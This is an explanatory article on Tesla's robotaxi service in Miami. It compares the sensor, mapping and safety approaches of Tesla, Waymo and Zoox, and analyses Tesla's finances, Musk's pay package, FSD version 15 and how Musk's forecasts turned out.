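All three companies need cameras because only cameras can pick up the color of a traffic light or the words on a sign. They disagree about how to measure distance. A camera records a flat picture, so the software has to infer an object's distance from its size, position and movement between frames. This is harder when the object is far away. If a person 65 feet away is 85 pixels tall in the picture, the same person is only about 17 pixels tall at 330 feet. If the software relied on height alone, a one-pixel error would change its estimate by less than a foot at 65 feet but by nearly 20 feet at 330 feet. Real software estimates distance more accurately because it combines several clues.

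Lidar measures distance directly. It sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo. If the echo takes a time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the object is at a distance of

*d* = *ct*/2

A lidar pulse reflected off a car 150 feet away returns in about 300 billionths of a second. Lidar works in complete darkness because it supplies its own light. Radar works similarly with radio waves, producing a coarser picture but measuring speed directly and working better in rain and fog.

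The main argument for having all three is that one sensor can detect what another misses. If cameras missed an object once in 10,000 times and lidar missed it once in 1,000, both would miss it only once in 10 million times if their failures were unrelated. But the failures are often related. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time. Extra sensors also don't help if the software misinterprets what they detect.

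Tesla defends its use of cameras by pointing out that people drive with their eyes. Cameras are also cheap, which helps Tesla pursue its goal of selling the Cybercab for under $30,000 and building it in very large numbers. The cars Tesla sells to the public have cameras too, and they provide a huge supply of video from ordinary roads. Supporters add that with extra sensors, the software must determine which one to rely on when they disagree.

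One objection to relying on cameras alone is that human drivers also have a human brain, and that a car's cameras can fail and leave it with no backup. Tesla's early closing times give this objection some support, because Musk blamed them on the difficulty of seeing pets at night, which lidar would have made easier. Tesla then opened all night without adding lidar, so either better software solved enough of the problem or the company accepted the remaining risk.

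The companies also differ in how much they rely on maps. Waymo and Zoox record each street in detail before they serve it, including lanes, curbs and traffic lights. The car compares what its sensors detect with this map to find its position to within inches. The map also shows what the road should look like around the next corner. The drawback is that someone has to make the map and keep it current. Tesla depends much less on such maps, and its software works out the lanes as the car drives.

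In principle, this should let Tesla enter new places faster. San Antonio is good evidence for that, since Tesla's service area there grew far larger than its Miami one within a month. But in Miami, Tesla took more than four months to reach an area less than half the size of Waymo's. Waymo, which uses detailed maps, has still reached 14 cities.

The companies also differ in how their software turns what it detects into driving. Tesla trains a large neural network, mostly on examples of driving, to turn camera images into steering and braking. The network can learn habits that no engineer thought to write down, such as edging forward to see past a parked truck. But when it makes a mistake, engineers may struggle to find out why, and retraining it to fix one mistake can cause another. Waymo and Zoox also use neural networks, but they keep detecting objects, predicting what those objects will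 do and choosing a path more separate, so engineers can test each stage on its own. This approach takes more engineering, and an error at one stage can still cause errors in the next.

Waymo's problems this spring show the limits of better sensors. Lidar can locate a traffic cone to within inches, but the car still has to determine which side to drive on. The road is also least likely to match a map in a construction zone. Standing water can look like flat road, and neither cameras nor lidar readily show how deep it is.

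Federal rules don't favor either approach. In its ruling on Zoox, NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for automated driving, and it is now funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first ones. Until they exist, crash rates are the best way to compare the approaches.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has much more safety evidence than Tesla. Its latest analysis, from September 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June. It compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with estimates for human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

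| Type of crash | Waymo's reported reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo also says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is an 82 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185, or one per 1.5 million miles.

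Waymo did this analysis itself, and like Tesla's safety report, it depends on the human benchmark. The benchmark works out to 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, almost twice the national rate for police-reported crashes of every kind. City driving may explain part of the gap, and Waymo may have adjusted for unreported injuries, but the figure may still be too high.

Even if the true benchmark were only half as high, human drivers would have had about 513 injury crashes, and Waymo's 185 would still be 64 percent fewer. Chance can't explain a gap that large over so many miles either. Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in those five cities.

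Tesla's safety report assumed that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, or 2.9 per million. That looked suspiciously high by national standards, but it is lower than Waymo's benchmark. Either Tesla's figure is more reasonable than it looked, or both companies chose benchmarks that make them look safer. Both have an incentive to do that, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either benchmark is fair. A generous benchmark is a bigger problem for Tesla, because its report covers only about a hundredth as many miles as Waymo's.

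None of this shows that lidar is the reason for Waymo's safety record. Waymo has also spent longer developing its software, chosen its own cities and routes, and gained years of experience running a driverless service. Its record is strong evidence that a car with lidar, radar and maps can be safer than a human driver, but it doesn't show whether a car with only cameras could do as well.

Miami isn't one of the five cities in the analysis. Waymo presumably uses much the same software there, so its record elsewhere is a good reason to expect it to be safe in Miami. But a new climate can expose a weakness, as Atlanta's floods did. For a cautious Miami resident choosing between Waymo and Tesla on safety alone, Waymo is still the better choice, because the evidence for Tesla's safety comes from far fewer miles.

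### What people in Miami made of the cars

The waiting list of nearly 10,000 is the best evidence that many residents wanted to try a driverless car. It doesn't measure how many others disliked the idea, because it includes only people who signed up for a ride.

Few reactions have been published, and the most vivid is about a Waymo. In July, members of the Cuban podcast Fuera De Serie filmed their first ride and posted the video on TikTok, where it drew more than 50,000 views within days. As the car pulled away, one of them told it, "You didn't check the mirror or anything, you went all crazy" (Valdez, 2026, *Cubans Experience Driverless Taxi in Miami for the First Time*). The riders were also surprised that they could play their own music through the app.

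The local press was friendly but somewhat critical. When Waymo launched, the Miami Herald reported that no government agency routinely regulates such a service. Most early accounts of Tesla's service came from enthusiasts, so they reveal little about what people in Fontainebleau or West Miami thought of the cars.

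## The launch and Tesla's move from cars to AI and robotics

Tesla gets almost three quarters of its revenue from cars, but Elon Musk describes it as an AI and robotics company. Reuters presented the Miami launch as part of Tesla's shift from cars to AI and robotics. Two or three Model Ys can't noticeably affect the finances of a company that takes in $28 billion a quarter, so the launch matters mainly as evidence of whether that shift is working.

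### What Musk means

Musk thinks a car and a humanoid robot can run on the same kind of software. On the July earnings call, he described the approach as "photons in, controls out" (AllMind transcript, 2026). A neural network like the one that turns camera images into steering and braking would also move the limbs of Tesla's robot, Optimus. Musk also wants to use this approach to operate a computer screen, in a product called Digital Optimus.

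On this view, a car is valuable mainly because it can carry the software. "We're not making a non-Robotaxi," Musk told analysts in October 2024, according to The Information. A year later he spoke of bringing "AI into the real world", as Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* reported. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) makes the more modest claim that shareholders should expect profits from AI, software and fleets to accompany hardware profits, not replace them.

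Tesla removed the production lines for two of its older cars, the Model S and Model X, from its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for its Optimus robot.

### What the accounts show

The table compares the quarters before and after the Miami launch. The later figures come from Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) and 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026).

| Billions of dollars | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
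|---|---|---|
| Car revenue | 20.52 | 20.56 |
| Total revenue | 28.24 | 28.05 |
| Operating income | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Net income | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Research and development | 2.37 | 2.76 |
| Capital spending | 5.79 | 4.73 |

Tesla doesn't report robotaxi revenue separately. Its three revenue lines (cars, energy, and "services and other") add up to the total in both quarters, so one of them must include the fares, probably "services and other".

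Robotaxi revenue can't be large. Tesla's cars had driven about 2 million unsupervised miles in total by the end of September. Even on the generous assumptions that the whole service, including the Bay Area, drove 5 million paid miles in the third quarter and charged $3 for each, it would have taken in $15 million, or 0.05 percent of Tesla's revenue.

Tesla earns much more from driving software for private owners. It counted 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter, including customers who bought the software outright. If 900,000 customers pay about $100 a month, Tesla takes in about $270 million a quarter, or 1 percent of its revenue. More than 75 percent of new Teslas delivered in North America now come with a subscription, up from about 55 percent a quarter earlier. A driverless taxi is a good advertisement for this software, so the Miami service could be worth running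 even at a loss, although nobody can measure how many subscriptions result from it.

Tesla is still a carmaker by revenue, but its spending fits Musk's description better. It spent 69 percent more on research and development in the third quarter than a year earlier, and it named AI and other research projects among the main reasons its operating income fell by 56 percent. Second-quarter net income overstates the health of the business because it included a gain of about $1 billion on Tesla's stake in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

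In January Tesla expected capital spending of more than $20 billion in 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026), and by July it expected more than $25 billion. In October it cut the forecast to $20 billion, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026). The finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, attributed the cut to efficient management. Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, asked whether Tesla had only moved the spending to later quarters or whether Robotaxi and Optimus were running far behind schedule. His question is reasonable because the money pays for Cybercab and Optimus production lines, AI computing and a chip factory that Tesla is planning with SpaceX.

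Tesla has installed enough equipment to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, though it warns that this figure is capacity, not current production. It has also begun making Optimus robots in Fremont and plans to use the first ones to collect training data. Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach a production rate of one million robots a year.

Tesla may also merge with SpaceX, whose AI model, Grok, already runs in Tesla's cars (Euronews, *Tesla profit falls 43% as it explores possible SpaceX merger*, 2026).

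### The pay package

Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk on November 6, 2025, with more than 75 percent of votes cast in favor. The package could give him shares worth about $1 trillion over ten years. It has 12 parts, and to earn each one Musk must meet an operating target and a target for Tesla's market value. The market value targets range from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion.

The operating targets are a million robotaxis in commercial operation, 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active FSD subscriptions, a million robots and eight profit targets. Musk could therefore miss the robotaxi target and still earn most of the award if Tesla's market value and profits rose enough.

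Before the vote, Musk said he was uneasy about building a "robot army" without strong influence over the company, according to Longport. The package was partly about control, since it would give him more votes as well as more wealth.

Because of the award, Tesla's delivery figures now include unsupervised Robotaxis that it puts into service itself. A new Cybercab in Miami would therefore count toward both the award's robotaxi target and its target of 20 million vehicles. Tesla has passed 10 million deliveries but has only about 1,300 robotaxis, or 0.13 percent of the robotaxi target.

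At 10 percent growth a week, 1,300 cars would become a million in about 70 weeks. Growth would have to slow well before then, because Tesla would need to add about 90,000 cars in the last of those weeks, and its factories together now build about 36,000 a week.

### The business case

Tesla's case for a very large robotaxi business depends on four premises:

- The software works in a new city with little local effort.
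- Cameras and a cheap car make each mile cost less than it costs rivals.
- The fleet can grow quickly once Tesla has shown that the cars are safe.
- Private owners will add their own cars to the network.

Miami is a useful test of some of these and hardly any test of others.

### Moving the software to a new city

Elluswamy told investors in July that launching in new cities had taken relatively little work. He expected the time needed for each launch to keep falling toward zero, until Tesla could open whole states at once.

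Tesla's Florida launches give him some support. It opened in Miami, Orlando and Tampa within 18 days, which would have been hard if each city had needed months of special engineering. But the Miami service started with a few cars in a small area and took until November to reach downtown. A company that needed a lot of local preparation could also have done that.

Tesla could reply that it was only being careful with a new service, and its much faster expansion in San Antonio makes this credible. The premise looks more likely now than it did in July, mostly because of what happened in Texas.

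### The cost of a mile

The Cybercab's lower price is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the purchase prices suggest. A $30,000 Cybercab that lasts 250,000 miles costs 12 cents a mile to buy, while a $100,000 car with more sensors and the same life would cost 40 cents. On a five-mile ride, for which Tesla charges around $10 in Texas, the difference is $1.40, or somewhat more once the empty miles between rides are included.

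Staff can cost far more. Suppose a remote employee costs $40 an hour and a car averages 10 miles an hour over the day, including stops. Supervision then costs $4 a mile if each employee watches one car, but 10 cents a mile if each watches 40. Tesla has not published how many cars each employee supervises, so outsiders cannot tell whether its low fares reflect low costs.

The Miami launch is the weakest test of this premise so far, because customers there can't ride in the cheap car yet. Tesla's supporters can fairly argue that early costs are a poor guide, because a small fleet spreads the cost of charging lots, cleaners and support staff over very few rides. But their argument depends on the cost per ride falling as the fleet grows, and Tesla hasn't provided any evidence that it does.

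### Safety first, then scale

In April 2026 Musk told investors that safety validation was the factor limiting the service's growth. In July he called the problem the "march of nines". A system that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, and each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth. Musk said eight nines would be ideal but didn't say what he was counting. If he meant miles, that is one failure per 100 million miles, close to the fatal crash rate for American drivers.

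He was cautious because a single injury would make headlines around the world and prompt regulators to act against the company. This may explain why Tesla used so few of its Miami cars at first.

On the same call, an analyst from Wells Fargo asked why Tesla kept adding cities before it had a large fleet in one, when its fleet was still in the dozens. Elluswamy said Tesla wanted to prove that its software was general, and that miles driven were a better measure than the number of cars because each car drives almost continuously. Taneja said small fleets in many places would expose operational problems before they became expensive. Lars Moravy, the head of vehicle engineering, blamed regulations that differ between cities and states.

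Moravy's explanation doesn't fit Miami because Florida's law is permissive. Taneja's fits much better, since early riders there had trouble booking rides and starting the car, and a company would want to find such faults with three cars instead of 300.

Tesla achieved the growth that Musk and Elluswamy promised. In July Musk said miles driven were growing by more than 10 percent a week. Tesla's announced totals imply that unsupervised miles grew by about 17 percent a week from July 22 to September 3, and by 19 percent a week from then until late October. The Wells Fargo analyst's objection was good in July but is much weaker now.

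Besides safety, production capacity limits Tesla's robotaxi fleet. At its present capacity, Tesla would need up to eight years to build a million Cybercabs. It could also use Model Ys, but that would leave fewer to sell, and it already struggles to get enough batteries for its existing orders.

### FSD version 15

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to the first customers on November 21 and planned a wider release in December. Drivers still have to supervise it. The new version includes a vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a representation of the scene. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and uses it in private cars, Robotaxis and Optimus. This sharing is the clearest evidence that Musk's phrase "AI company" describes how Tesla builds its products as well as how he promotes them.

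According to Tesla, version 15 needs 25 times fewer critical interventions, in which a driver must step in to prevent something dangerous. In Musk's terms, that is an improvement of about 1.4 nines. Tesla didn't publish the underlying rate. In *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, Faisal (2026) reported Electrek's estimate that the improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions.

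That figure is hard to compare with the rate for human drivers, who have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. The software alone would have such crashes ten times as often as a person if every critical intervention prevented one, and about as often if only one in ten did. Electrek's estimate is too rough to confirm or refute Musk's written claim that version 15 already drives better than humans.

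Several of the improvements would help in Miami. 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) reports that V15 is better at avoiding deep standing water, recognizing small animals and potholes, and controlling speed in school zones and bad weather. These closely match the problems Robotaxi has had this year.

Elluswamy said in July that the Robotaxis already ran early builds of version 15, with about 40 percent of the planned work merged. When the service closed early in September because of grey kittens, its cars were therefore running some of the new software. Part of the 25-fold gain may already be in the Robotaxi crash record, so it would be a mistake to expect another 25-fold improvement on that record.

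### Owners' cars

Tesla could use customers' private cars to expand its robotaxi network without being limited by factory output. If 1 percent of its 1.74 million FSD customers lent their cars, Tesla would gain about 17,000 robotaxis, 13 times its present fleet.

On the October earnings call, Elluswamy said that unsupervised driving would reach some customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). That forecast was about cars driving their owners, and carrying paying passengers would be a further step.

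Many older cars won't be able to do either without new parts. Tesla has acknowledged that cars with its Hardware 3 computer can't support unsupervised FSD. Shareholders ranked a question about free upgrades fifth for the October call, but Tesla skipped it and answered less popular ones. In July Musk had said upgrading these cars would make financial sense "at some point".

There is no evidence from Miami on this premise, since Tesla has not said that any owner's car carries customers there. Florida law probably allows owners' cars to do so, but it would raise practical questions that don't arise with Tesla's own fleet, such as who would clean the car, charge it, fetch it when it gets stuck and pay for the insurance that Florida requires. The owner could also end up in court after a crash.

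Another objection is that owners want their cars at the same times as everyone else, so the extra cars would be unavailable at rush hour. But most private cars are parked for most of the day, including many office workers' cars at lunchtime and on weekday evenings. A car that carried passengers only when its owner didn't need it would still help, especially on Friday and Saturday nights. A more serious problem is that owners have to trust that the fares are worth the wear, mess and risk, and Tesla can't show them figures from Miami or anywhere else.

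### Forecasts and outcomes

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; about 1,300 now |
| July 2025 | Service to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two areas, with an employee in every customer's car |
| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | The same two areas |
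| January 2026 | Miami in the first half of 2026 | Opened July 3 |
| January 2026 | Dozens of cities by the end of 2026 | Eight driverless cities, plus the Bay Area |
| July 2026 | Miles growing by more than 10 percent a week | 17 to 19 percent a week until late October |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in some owners' cars around the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) covers the October 2025 forecast, which included Florida. Tesla had forecast three months earlier that it would reach half the population. The October forecast was much smaller, but Tesla still missed it.

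The January forecast of dozens of cities will almost certainly be wrong too, with less than four weeks left. Tesla is also far short of reaching half the population. The metropolitan areas around its eight driverless cities hold roughly 34 million people, a tenth of the country, and many of them live outside the service areas.

Musk's least accurate forecasts were about when Tesla's self-driving software would be good enough. His forecasts of how fast a working service would grow, including the Miami target, were much more accurate.

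The forecast for owners' cars is more like the earlier forecasts that failed. In July 2025 Musk expected unsupervised driving for private owners in some places by the end of that year, and he was confident that owners could add their cars to the fleet in 2026. The new date is more credible than those were, because Tesla now runs over a thousand robotaxis on closely related software. Still, a delay into late 2027 or beyond would not be surprising, because owners will expect their cars to go anywhere in any weather.

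### The share price on July 6

Tesla's shares reportedly rose about 6 percent on Monday, July 6, the first trading day after the Miami launch. It is unclear whether that was the closing figure or a gain from earlier in the day.

The launch can't explain all of Monday's rise in Tesla's stock. US stock markets were closed on Friday, July 3, for Independence Day, so Monday's price reflected everything investors had learned since Thursday. That day, Tesla reported record second-quarter deliveries that beat Wall Street's estimates. Investors could react to the report during Thursday's session, so the Miami launch may explain more of Monday's rise than if the report had come out after trading ended. But analysts often revise their forecasts in the days after a delivery report, and some buyers may have waited for those revisions.

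Tesla's share price also moves a lot without a launch. On October 21 the shares rose 3.4 percent to close at $386.47, then fell more than 3 percent that evening after the company published its results. To isolate the effect of the Miami launch, one would have to subtract at least the movement of the whole market and the effect of the deliveries, and nobody can measure the deliveries' effect with much confidence.

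At October's share price Tesla was worth about $1.25 trillion, and 6 percent of that is $75 billion, which is certainly more than the fares could explain. If the Miami launch did move the price, it did so by making a much larger business seem more likely. It may have made that business seem slightly more likely, because Tesla had dropped its date for Miami in April, leaving investors unsure when the service would open.

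### Why analysts disagree

Tesla's October share price was about 425 times its earnings per share over the previous four quarters. That price is too high for a carmaker with flat sales and makes sense only if profits grow enormously.

The investment firm ARK Invest, one of Tesla's best-known supporters, predicted in 2024 that Tesla's share price would reach $2,600 in 2029, with robotaxis accounting for nearly 90 percent of the company's value by then. Supporters argue that Tesla already has the factories, the software and millions of customers, so once the cars are safe enough it can add them faster than any rival. The fleet's growth since July supports this view.

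Sceptics can accept that growth. 苏 argues that the new businesses are still too small to change Tesla's finances, and that steady income from the Cybercab will depend on fleet size, usage, running costs and regulation. Khurshid has a similar worry about delayed spending. If Tesla is saving $5 billion because its projects are late, it isn't growing as fast as it could.

Neither side can yet show that any ride has made a profit, and the sceptics have the stronger argument about current earnings. The supporters' case on growth is stronger than it was when the Miami service launched.
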